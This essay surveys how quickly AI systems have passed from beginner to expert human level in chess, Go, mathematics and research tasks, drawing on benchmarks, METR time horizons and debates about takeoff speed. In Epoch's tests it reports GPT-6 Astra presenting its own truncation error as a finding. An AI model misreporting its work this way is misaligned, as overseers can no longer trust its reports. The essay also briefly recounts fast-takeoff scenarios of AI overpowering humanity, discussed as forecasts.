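| Training time | Level of play |
|---|---|
| 0 hours | random moves |
| 3 hours | grabs stones greedily, like a human beginner |
| 19 hours | understands the fundamentals of life and death, influence and territory |
| 36 hours | stronger than the version that beat Lee Sedol |
| 72 hours | beats that version 100–0 |

AlphaGo Zero reached beginner level after three hours of training and took another 33 hours to surpass the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol. Even with progress this fast, getting to the bottom of the human range took only a small part of the time. The program also learned in a different order from people. It understood ladders, a capturing sequence that people learn among their first lessons, only much later in training.

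A more general version, AlphaZero, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with the same method. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero passed the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, the champion shogi program Elmo in under two hours, and the Lee Sedol version of AlphaGo after eight.

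These times depend on how much hardware runs at once. AlphaZero used 5,000 specialized chips to generate its practice games, and a single chip would have needed more than two years to do four hours of that work. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in its first three days. A person playing ten games a day would need over 1,300 years to play that many. Projects with less computing power took far longer. Leela Zero, which spread its training over many computers online, ran for several years (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019). Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, used a different method to train a program from scratch on seven graphics chips, and it took five months to reach about AlphaGo's level.

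The field's crossing time includes the decades people spent inventing the methods, while a training run's crossing time measures only how fast a machine learns once those methods exist. AlphaZero learned chess in hours, but it did so eleven years after Rybka had passed the best humans. *How Broad is the Human Cognitive Spectrum?* counts only the field's time for this reason, though it acknowledges that the leap during self-play may be more relevant to how quickly a transformative AI would cross the human range.

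This concession matters most if the first finished version of a new kind of system is already far ahead of everything before it. AlphaGo Zero was not that far ahead. It climbed from random play to a rating of 5,185 during its full 40-day run, but that was only 327 points above AlphaGo Master, the previous best Go program. The first AlphaGo made a larger step, about 1,200 points, over programs like Crazy Stone. For people outside the laboratory, the gap between one finished system and the next matters more than how fast a system learns during a run.

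### From board games to general intelligence

In *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, Grace (2015) used the slow crossings before AlphaGo to argue that if narrow AI usually takes decades to cross the human range, general AI will need some time to get from minimum-wage work to at least the competence of an AI researcher. She added that backgammon had taken about two decades, and that machine translation and driving seemed to be moving gradually through the range. She thought that combining many skills, each crossing the range slowly and at different times, would probably not make general performance change much faster, and she saw no reason for a more general method to progress faster than a narrow one. The point about combining skills holds for average performance, but not necessarily for a job that needs every skill at once.

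The sample is also small and unusual. AI Impacts warns that the best-documented cases are board games and that slow crossings may be less common elsewhere. Researchers can date a crossing only where people and machines do the same task and their results are recorded. Developers often test programs only against experts, which leaves no data on the lower half of the range. In limit poker, for instance, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* could date only the 18 years from an above-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015.

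The choice of cases could bias the result in either direction. Machines overtook people at arithmetic too easily to leave a long record, and Grace acknowledges that the quick crossings she knew of were mostly easy or narrow problems. But a list of completed crossings also leaves out the slowest ones, which are still unfinished. AI Impacts thought that robots handling objects were still in the clumsy part of the human range on some tasks, with no sign that they would soon leave it.

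Chess programs also owed much of their progress to steadily faster computers. Grace estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points. If hardware doubled every two years, it would account for 735 to 1,470 of the 2,100 points that programs gained between 1957 and 2006. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that better algorithms contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware in areas including chess and Go. For more recent years, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30% to 50% of the gains in chess to hardware and the rest to algorithms. General AI might progress less evenly if it depends more on new algorithms or data, as Grace suggests.

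Grace's most interesting reason for doubt is that human thinking may benefit more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Doubling brain size is a change of about seven standard deviations among people, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the correlation between brain size and intelligence is one-third, that would correspond to a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence. Grace estimates that this gain is worth roughly 300 Elo points, using a figure she calls unjustified from a book on chess talent. Going from beginner to champion would then take seven doublings, or 14 years at two years each, instead of 49.

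That estimate is very rough. A correlation among people doesn't show that enlarging a brain would make it smarter, and doubling a brain's size would take it far outside the normal human range. But the estimate shows how a general AI could, without any self-improvement, cross the range of human ability several times faster than chess programs did.

People wrote much of the knowledge in the early chess and draughts programs by hand. The two fastest stretches, ImageNet from 2012 and Go from 2015, came after developers turned to large neural networks that learn from data or practice. Language models are also large neural networks, so the half-century in chess is probably a poor guide to how long they take to pass through the human range, though two cases are too few to establish a rule.

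## How long language models have taken to pass through the human range

Chess programs and chess players share a rating scale. Language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task set in words, share no such scale with people. Researchers test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and each benchmark covers only a narrow range of ability. Two early models would both score zero on research mathematics, and two recent ones would both get nearly full marks on school mathematics, even if one model in each pair were much better than the other. To work out when models passed through the human range, researchers have to combine many benchmarks into one scale and then place people on it.

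The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's March 2026 post *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* adds people to a scale that other researchers had built for models.

### People and models on one axis

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, built the original scale. Their method resembles item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Every model has a capability C, and every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

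score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve as the Elo formula, with a benchmark in place of the opponent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used a computer to search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to reproducing those scores. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

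Like the Elo scale, this one has no natural zero. It also has no natural unit, because doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes leaves the predictions unchanged. A capability of 2.5 therefore means little by itself. To make the numbers meaningful, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab entered groups of people as if they were models, using scores from published studies.

| Group | Capability | When the best models reached it |
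|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | close in early 2026 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The average humans were mostly crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. The skilled generalists were educated people working outside their own subject, such as physicists answering biology questions. Most of the domain experts had a doctorate in the subject or were studying for one. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 1.54 and a slope of 1, the formula gives scores of 27% for the average human, 50% for the skilled generalist, 73% for the domain expert and 95% for the top performer.

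By these dates, models took two to three years to go from the level of the average human to that of the domain expert on technical and scientific questions. Going from the average human to the top performer would take about five years. The Lab's 95% interval for when models reach the top performer's level runs from May 2027 to March 2028.

The domain expert is halfway between the average human and the top performer, 1.99 units from each. That looks more like Hofstadter's picture, with Einstein far off to the right, than like Yudkowsky's. It also means that a model can match people with doctorates on their own subject and still have half the human range ahead of it.

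### Two scores at the top

The upper half of the range depends on very little data. Most human groups have only two to four scores, and the top performers have two. A leading player scored 90% on GeoBench, a test of recognizing where a photograph was taken, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90% on MATH, a collection of competition problems. The medallist's score covers all five levels of difficulty, but the Lab entered it under the hardest level alone, which probably places the top performers too high. In later work, the Lab moved the medallist down to the domain expert group.

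Small errors in a score matter most near 100%. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, someone who scores 95% instead of 90% moves up by 0.75 units, three-quarters of the step from skilled generalist to domain expert. The forecast for October 2027 also extends a straight line well beyond the data. The strongest model in the set, GPT-5, was at 2.81, so the line has to rise another 1.72 units to reach the top performers.

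The Lab left eight of the 38 benchmarks out of the fit because people find them easy and models have found them hard. They include tests of common sense and simple visual puzzles. When the Lab put them back, the average human ranked above both the skilled generalist and the domain expert. This happened because ordinary people had mostly taken the common-sense tests, while experts had mostly taken hard scientific ones. In the fit, a test's difficulty depends on how badly models do on it, so a high score for common sense counted as great ability. The dates in the table therefore apply only to technical and scientific questions.

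A reader of the post objected that average people, generalists and experts all still had jobs, so models could not have passed them in any ordinary sense. The Lab replied that real experts had taken these tests, with limited time, and had scored lower than the leading models. Both are right, because answering exam questions is only one part of an expert's job, and models passed experts at that part first.

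### Four axes instead of one

One axis cannot describe test-takers who find opposite things hard. Most people can solve ARC-AGI puzzles, in which they work out a rule from a few coloured grids, but can only guess at doctoral-level science questions. Many models do the reverse. In late summer 2026 the Lab therefore fitted the scores again with four abilities for each test-taker, θ₁ to θ₄. Each benchmark has four weights, a₁ to a₄, for how much it draws on each ability, as well as a difficulty d and a score g that pure guessing would earn:

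expected score = g + (1 − g) × S(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

S is the same S-shaped curve as before. Because the formula adds the abilities together, strength in one can make up for weakness in another. The Lab named each ability axis after the benchmarks that depend almost entirely on it, and did not choose the axes in advance.

| Axis | Where the best models stood in late August 2026 | Forecast |
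|---|---|---|
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | above every human group | already past |
| Agentic work (long tasks on a computer) | about level with the skilled generalist | committee of experts by mid-2027 |
| Abstract puzzles | above the average human, about level with the skilled generalist | domain expert by spring 2027, top performer by mid-2028 |
| Older question-answering tests | unknown, because nobody had run them on recent models | none |

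The result for science is less impressive than it looks because these tests mainly measure breadth of memory. Every model since 2023 scores above the human groups on this axis, including models that nobody would have trusted with research. On one chemistry benchmark, the best model scored 81% and people with chemistry doctorates scored 43%. The model has an advantage there because it has read about every area of chemistry, while a chemist knows one area well.

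The other two crossings are less certain. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark had a score, and the fit did not produce a single answer until the Lab assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything and that a new version of a model usually improves on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed people differently, with models still below the average human at abstract puzzles but about to pass every human group at agentic work.

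The figures for abstract puzzles were also out of date within weeks. Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1* lists scores of 95% and 90% for two models released in September 2026 on ARC-AGI-2, one of the benchmarks that define the axis. The average human test-taker scores 60%, although panels of people solve nearly all the puzzles. On the newer ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Models may therefore reach expert level on this axis before the Lab's date of spring 2027.

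### Mathematics from school problems to open conjectures

Mathematics is the best single ability to follow, because people and models have taken many of the same tests, from primary school to research level.

| Date | What models did | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|
| October 2021 | 55% on a sample of school word problems (GSM8K) | children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% |
| June 2022 | 50% on MATH | a computer science doctoral student scored 40% |
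| September 2024 | 95% on 500 problems from MATH | a three-time Olympiad gold medallist scored 90% |
| July 2025 | gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | about a tenth of the contestants won gold |
| September 2026 | 94% on FrontierMath | teams of gifted students and experts solved 35% between them |
| May to November 2026 | settled famous open problems | nobody had solved them |

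In 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of problems that take a few steps of ordinary arithmetic, such as working out how many eggs a farmer has left to sell. OpenAI's best system at the time did slightly worse than a small group of children. Qualified adults with at least a bachelor's degree score 97%, so language models were then near the bottom of the human range for mathematics.

On the MATH benchmark, language models took 27 months to get from the score of a doctoral student who did not especially like mathematics to that of a gold medallist. Google's Minerva passed the student's score in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 passed the medallist's in September 2024.

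At the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems. Five contestants solved all six, so the best teenagers were still ahead. FrontierMath is harder, with problems that can take specialists hours or days. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in October 2026 that models had reached 94% on it by September. OpenAI reports a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the hardest tier. The human figure of 35% comes from about forty people who could use the internet but had only four and a half hours, so it is a low bar.

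In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November.

Language models thus took about five years to go from a child's level at word problems to results that the best mathematicians had sought for decades. Chess programs took 49 years to go from beginner to champion, about ten times as long. The ratio is similar in the upper part of the range. Chess programs took about 33 years to get from an average player's rating to the champion's, while language models took 27 months to get from the doctoral student's level to the medallist's.

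The comparison with chess depends on when AI is taken to have entered the human range in mathematics. In 1964 Daniel Bobrow, then a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote a program that solved algebra word problems in a restricted form of English. Counting from then, AI took 62 years to pass through the range, longer than it took in chess. But Bobrow's program did not develop into the systems that later proved theorems, whereas chess programs improved more or less continuously from 1957. Five years is therefore the better figure for how fast the present kind of AI moved through the range, while 62 years is how long researchers took to find a method that could do it.

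The top of the range is also harder to define in mathematics than in chess, where a program that beats the champion is better at the whole game. A model that proves a famous theorem has done something no mathematician could, but mathematicians also invent theories and decide which questions deserve attention, and no benchmark in the table covers those tasks. The five years therefore apply only to solving problems that someone has already stated.

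Mathematics is also one of the models' best subjects. The research group Epoch AI publishes an index of model capability based on the method of Ho and colleagues. On this index, GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, according to Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Models may take longer to pass through the human range in other abilities.

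### Choosing experiments

Unlike someone solving a set mathematical problem, a scientist must also decide what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as choosing the data on which to train a language model. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, a second AI (always Claude Opus 4.8) writes all the code and runs it, and the person or model then reads the results and chooses the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

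Twenty-four experts took part, at least two for each problem. They had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford University. The standard for each problem was the best human attempt, and a model's skill was its efficiency relative to that attempt. If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needs 20, the model rates 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 rated 2.3 on a scale where 1 matches the experts, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much as they did. Claude Fable 5.1 rated about 1.7, but its interval includes 1, so it may be no better than the experts. The test favours models in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems with quick feedback and easily checked results, and much research has neither.

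How fast models cross the human range depends on the measure. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used, have doubled every 14.6 months throughout. Jaffe and Sherburn tested no beginners, so nobody knows how wide the human range is on either measure. If skill at choosing experiments varied tenfold among people, as publication counts did in Shockley's laboratories, models would cross that range in ten months by efficiency and in four years by final score.

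Models do worse when asked to judge research proposals. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, gave them 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. A score so close to guessing more likely means poor judgement, although a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose points for disagreeing with them.

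METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI systems, compared how much people and AI agents must spend to achieve the same improvement. Its test was a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that AI agents achieved more than people for the same money only on budgets of at most $3,300. The best agents in the test, from the first half of 2026, gained 1% to 1.5% in speed. Opus 5.5 was not among them.

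### Whole jobs at a research organization

TasteVal isolates one skill and gives the programming to another system, while Epoch AI tested models on entire tasks from its own work, such as planning a research project or designing a graphic. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 version, in which each task has a list of requirements and a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the AI. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

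The failures came mostly from poor judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was testing too little text to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a cluttered graph. Both did better at coding and data analysis, where the task was clearer.

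A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of the two leaders, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two scored nearly the same on Epoch's benchmark index. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre, so even here the answer depends on which humans the models are compared with.

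This need not contradict TasteVal, because a model can average 82% and still fail every task. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each one, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. If that chance rises to 98%, it will meet all ten 82% of the time. An employer who accepts only finished work can therefore see steady improvement on the individual requirements as a sudden passage through the human range.

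The finding that models met the standard on no task also depends partly on how Epoch chose the tasks. If a test drops each task once models can do it, models will always fail the tasks that remain. By October, Epoch had removed basic chart-making because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Freelance work gives a measure without this problem. The Remote Labor Index consists of real projects that clients had paid professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. When the index came out, the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 later reached 8.3%, and Fable 5 reached 15.8%. Progress is fast,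 but in 2026 models still did worse than a paid professional on most of these projects, although they were already proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's best-known measure replaces test scores with time. It asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to a model and fits a curve:

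chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon is measured in human time, so a model with a four-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person four hours.

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
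|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

Most of these figures come from journalist Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last figure, which METR published in May 2026, comes from the Faster, Please! article *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. The increase from 30 seconds to 16 hours is almost eleven doublings in about three and a half years, or one every four months.

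The horizon shrinks if success has to be more reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of only 27 minutes at 80% success. The curve through that point and the headline figure of nearly five hours implies a horizon of about seven minutes at 90%. An employer who needs work to be right nine times in ten would therefore find the model much less capable than the headline figure suggests.

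The most recent horizons are also very uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that finding where a model starts to fail requires tasks that are too hard for it, and that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR added longer tasks, but Mythos Preview was already at the limit of what the new set could measure. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities useful for AI research were rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

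Even a precise horizon would not show how long models take to cross the human range. It compares a model with skilled workers on tasks those workers can do, and does not show where a beginner or a brilliant programmer would fall. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin adds that the sample of workers was small and biased, and the tasks unrealistic. A computer can score every task, and none requires dealing with other people or AI agents. Real work often has no clear end point and involves colleagues whose aims change.

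Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google released in 2026 about how their own staff use AI. The tasks that AI completed at these companies were much shorter than the trend would suggest. At 80% success, the horizon inside OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of the trend had predicted. This is good evidence that horizons on tidy tasks overstate what models can do in an office, but weaker evidence of a general slowdown, since the growth data cover a few months at one company.

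METR's work inside Anthropic points to faster progress on tasks that are easy to measure. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data and estimated that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. One of METR's main pieces of evidence was a graph of test scores for every model Anthropic had built, including three unreleased ones. The line on the graph becomes about twice as steep around October 2025.

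## Competing explanations of the pace near human level

In 2025 a user of X wrote that the chart with a tiny gap between village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky replied that he had underestimated the distance, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he pointed out that crossing it had taken less than 7% of AI's 75-year journey. He also thought AI had arguably reached the level of the village idiot only with GPT-4o or o1, which OpenAI released in 2024.

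In Alexander's example of a narrow human range, AI takes about five years to go from village idiot to Einstein, or 7% of the 75 years since 1950. Yudkowsky could accept that figure and still call the range narrow in calendar time. The range looks much wider when measured by development effort, because companies put far more money and computing power into AI in those five years than in earlier decades. Half of all the work since 1950 would fall in the last five years if yearly effort had doubled every five years, and 97% would if it had doubled every year.

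In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky said that GPT-4 was "hanging out for longer in a weird, near-human space" than he had pictured. He said he had thought too little about this intermediate stage because it is easier to picture a machine with every ability than one with only some.

### Space above Einstein or time to reach him

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, shared Yudkowsky's reply on a forum. He had long considered the village idiot claim the most obvious mistake made by Yudkowsky and his circle, and he complained that they had never publicly reckoned with it. Adam Scholl asked what evidence he had in mind. Scholl took the 2008 essay to mean that we can learn little from familiar differences in intelligence about how much intelligence is possible, and he did not see how recent AI was relevant to that claim. Shlegeris agreed and called his own reading sloppy.

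Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he had nothing to take back. The mistake was about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein", and neither had been discussing ability above Einstein's level. His concession therefore does not affect the premise that there is much room above the human range.

People in the thread also disagreed about how large the mistake was, and one commenter thought it was too soon to call it a mistake. The commenter argued that the best models barely reasoned until December 2024, and that eight months later two systems had won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. If AI reached Einstein's level within another couple of years, the commenter said, the drawing would look very accurate in hindsight.

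Another commenter answered with a passage from Yudkowsky's debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky expected a sudden local jump in ability on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". The commenter also quoted Alexander's description of a hard takeoff, in which someone has a toy AI as smart as a cow on 1 January, and by 1 February it has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun. A former employee of Yudkowsky's institute remembered the claim as being that AI would go from almost no capacity for intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. This person thought that many of the institute's other predictions made sense only on that assumption.

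A pace of "a few years" does not vindicate people who spoke of weeks. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis about five years after OpenAI's best system did worse than children at word problems, and nobody has yet built a ring around the sun. The passage from the Hanson debate is harder to refute, since it puts the jump "at some point" in AI's development, which could still lie ahead. Language models count most directly against the versions that put the jump inside the human range: Bostrom's "few moments" from village idiot to Witten, and Yudkowsky's month from "infra-idiot to ultra-Einstein".

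In 2023 a forum user tried to turn the drawing into a forecast, assuming that GPT-2 (2019) was roughly as intelligent as a chimpanzee and GPT-4 (March 2023) was above the village idiot. That step took four years, so the much smaller step to Einstein should have taken at most one more, but it took longer. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 counts as reaching Einstein's level, the second step took three years and eight months, almost as long as the first. These labels are very loose, though, and mathematics is one of the models' best subjects.

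### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky also said in his reply on X that his peers had seldom made a clear bet against him on this question, and that he had won the one they did make. That bet was with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected a more gradual takeoff. The two exchanged estimates in November 2021, and Christiano then set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that AI would win gold at the Olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that it would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold at 16% or more.

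Yudkowsky had given gold a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, so by Christiano's scoring, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold. If there had been no gold, the scoring would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only about 1.1 (0.92 ÷ 0.84). Christiano later added that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, so it would be reasonable not to update much.

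An OpenAI model achieved the gold in July 2025. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who wrote that the model worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. A prediction market on the question paid out for yes, and Christiano confirmed the result.

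Christiano had written in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, though by less if AI still could not solve the hardest problems. The models that won gold missed the sixth problem, the hardest that year. But he thought the bet had little bearing on whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate.

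The bet's outcome is evidence that progress was faster than Christiano expected. When he and Yudkowsky made their estimates, language models were near the bottom of the human range in mathematics, and they reached gold in under four years. The outcome doesn't show that AI passes through the human range in weeks, since even the step from silver to gold took a year after Google DeepMind's systems reached silver-medal standard in July 2024. A commenter who reread part of the two men's 2021 debate judged Yudkowsky more accurate on the Olympiad but put Christiano slightly ahead overall, because he had predicted more revenue and investment before human-level AI and a smoother rise in coding ability.

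Bostrom's later remarks leave the pace open. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, a conversation about his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, he wonders whether people will come to spend more time with AI companions than with each other. He says this might not have time to play out if AI timelines are really fast, so as a thought experiment he asks listeners to imagine AI frozen at its 2024 level, or at the level of a couple of years later. He also thinks a "solved world", where machines can do all the necessary work, might arrive soon after the transition to machine intelligence.

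### Five explanations

People who accept that AI has spent years near human level explain it in different ways, and more than one explanation can be true.

| Explanation | Why AI spends years in the human range | What should follow |
|---|---|---|
| Wide range | people differ greatly in ability | slow crossings in most fields, whatever the method |
| Human text | copying people brings a model to their level but not beyond | a slowdown near the level of the people who wrote the text |
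| Knowledge | models make up for weak reasoning by knowing a great deal | poor results where a model must learn from few examples |
| Computing power | each tenfold increase adds about the same amount of ability | a steady pace, with no change at human level |
| Untested claim | language models are not the general AI that Yudkowsky meant | a fast crossing once such AI exists |

### A wide range

One commenter thought the claim had been wrong from the start, regardless of what language models did, because people with similar brains perform so differently. Ten years earlier, Grace had rejected the inference that AI would cross the human range quickly because human brains are similar. AI Impacts likewise argues that the human range is substantial compared with the range below it, but does not address how far intelligence could extend above it.

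Another forum writer limits the claim to performance, arguing that people with equal background and motivation differ less in how fast they learn new tasks than in how well they do tasks they have learned, though they differ considerably in both. If so, the large gaps between people's results make their brains seem to differ more in learning ability than they do.

The best evidence that human ability spans a wide range predates language models. Chess and draughts programs took decades to go from beginner to champion, and they did not learn from human text, so learning from such text cannot explain their slow pace. Language models passed through the human range in mathematics in about a tenth of the time that chess programs needed. Unless people differ ten times less in mathematics than in chess, which is hard to believe, width alone cannot explain this difference, and the rate of progress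 must also have changed.

### Learning from human text

Thane Ruthenis, another participant in the thread, grants that AI did not follow the drawing but denies that a vast distance separates stupid people from clever ones. He argues that language models rose quickly to roughly human level because they learned to imitate text that people had written. Developers can easily collect ordinary people's text from the internet, but collecting enough text to imitate a brilliant person is very hard, so progress became much slower. A 2023 commenter had made a similar suggestion, contrasting language models with Go programs, which can generate unlimited practice games and have exact rules for determining who won.

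Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected that the measurements show no such slowdown, since the length of the tasks models can finish had grown smoothly and, if anything, faster after GPT-4 than before. Ruthenis answered that this was the wrong measure, arguing that a single training run takes a model from random output to near human level within months and requires developers only to supply more computing power, while every later advance requires new research by people. On this view, a sudden takeoff would require a system that keeps improving within the same run, from random output through human level to superintelligence.

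This reply measures the rise to human level by the length of a training run, but the rise beyond it by how long the whole field has taken. Across the whole field, reaching human level took about seventy years, and only a few years have passed since. Ruthenis still has a fair point that language models have not yet gone from random output to superhuman ability in a single training run, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

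Reinforcement learning is a better test of Ruthenis's theory that imitation held models back. A model tries a problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the steps that led to success more likely. The model can therefore find methods that no person wrote down. If the theory is right, this training should remove the limit, at least where a checker exists. Ruthenis expected little from it because he thought it used computing power less efficiently and carried over less well to other tasks.

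METR's time horizons allow a rough check of the imitation theory. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the horizon doubled three times, and each doubling took less than five months. From GPT-4 to o1, a model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, each doubling took about six months. From o1 to Claude Mythos Preview, each took about three and a half. So progress may have slowed after GPT-4, as the imitation theory predicts, and then sped up once developers trained models with reinforcement learning. The comparison rests on four models with uncertain horizons, so the slow stretch could be noise.

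The results in mathematics are harder to reconcile with the theory. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* quotes an OpenAI announcement that gives the time top humans need per problem on successive tests: about 0.1 minutes for school word problems, 1 minute for the MATH benchmark, 10 minutes for an American qualifying contest and 100 minutes for the Olympiad. That is a thousandfold increase in under four years. OpenAI credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, and Wei stressed in the quoted passage that the method was not narrow or task-specific. In 2026 models settled conjectures that no mathematician had been able to settle, which cannot be done merely by imitating existing proofs.

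A weaker form of the theory still holds, in which models stay closer to the level of the people they learned from when answers are hard to check. In November 2026, the month of the Riemann proof, models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for its own employees. Tasks such as judging a research plan or a cluttered graph give no clear reward to train on. But the range of tasks models can learn is widening, since they can now write Olympiad proofs, which run to several pages and are also hard to check.

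### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Another commenter in the 2025 thread divides mental performance into intelligence and knowledge. A model with mediocre intelligence can compensate with massive amounts of knowledge, including knowledge of how to solve problems. Performance rises more slowly with knowledge than with intelligence, so models that improve mainly by gaining knowledge will cross the human range slowly. The drawing could still be right about intelligence, with tiny changes in the brain separating idiots from geniuses.

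The commenter measures intelligence by how few examples a learner needs. People need far fewer than models do. A person improves much more from 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does. The theory also fits the tests of scientific knowledge, where models outscore chemists largely because they remember a wider range of facts. If the theory is right, combining the knowledge that models already have with a new method that learns from examples as efficiently as people do could bring a sudden leap in ability.

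One objection is that nobody has tried very hard to make game programs learn from few games, because practice games are so easy to generate. These programs also use networks about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain by the objector's rough estimate. Larger networks need fewer examples, so a network 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than a brain should need more examples than a brain does, even if its learning method is as good.

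The same objector doubts that a core of intelligence exists apart from knowledge. In experiments, human infants stand out from chimpanzees less for solving problems than for copying other people, including actions that serve no purpose. People also find it hard to apply a skill from one field to a distant one, and some great scientists hold foolish opinions outside their own subjects. A reader replied that children also replay in their minds what they saw and draw new concepts from it, which sounds much like the core that the objector doubts.

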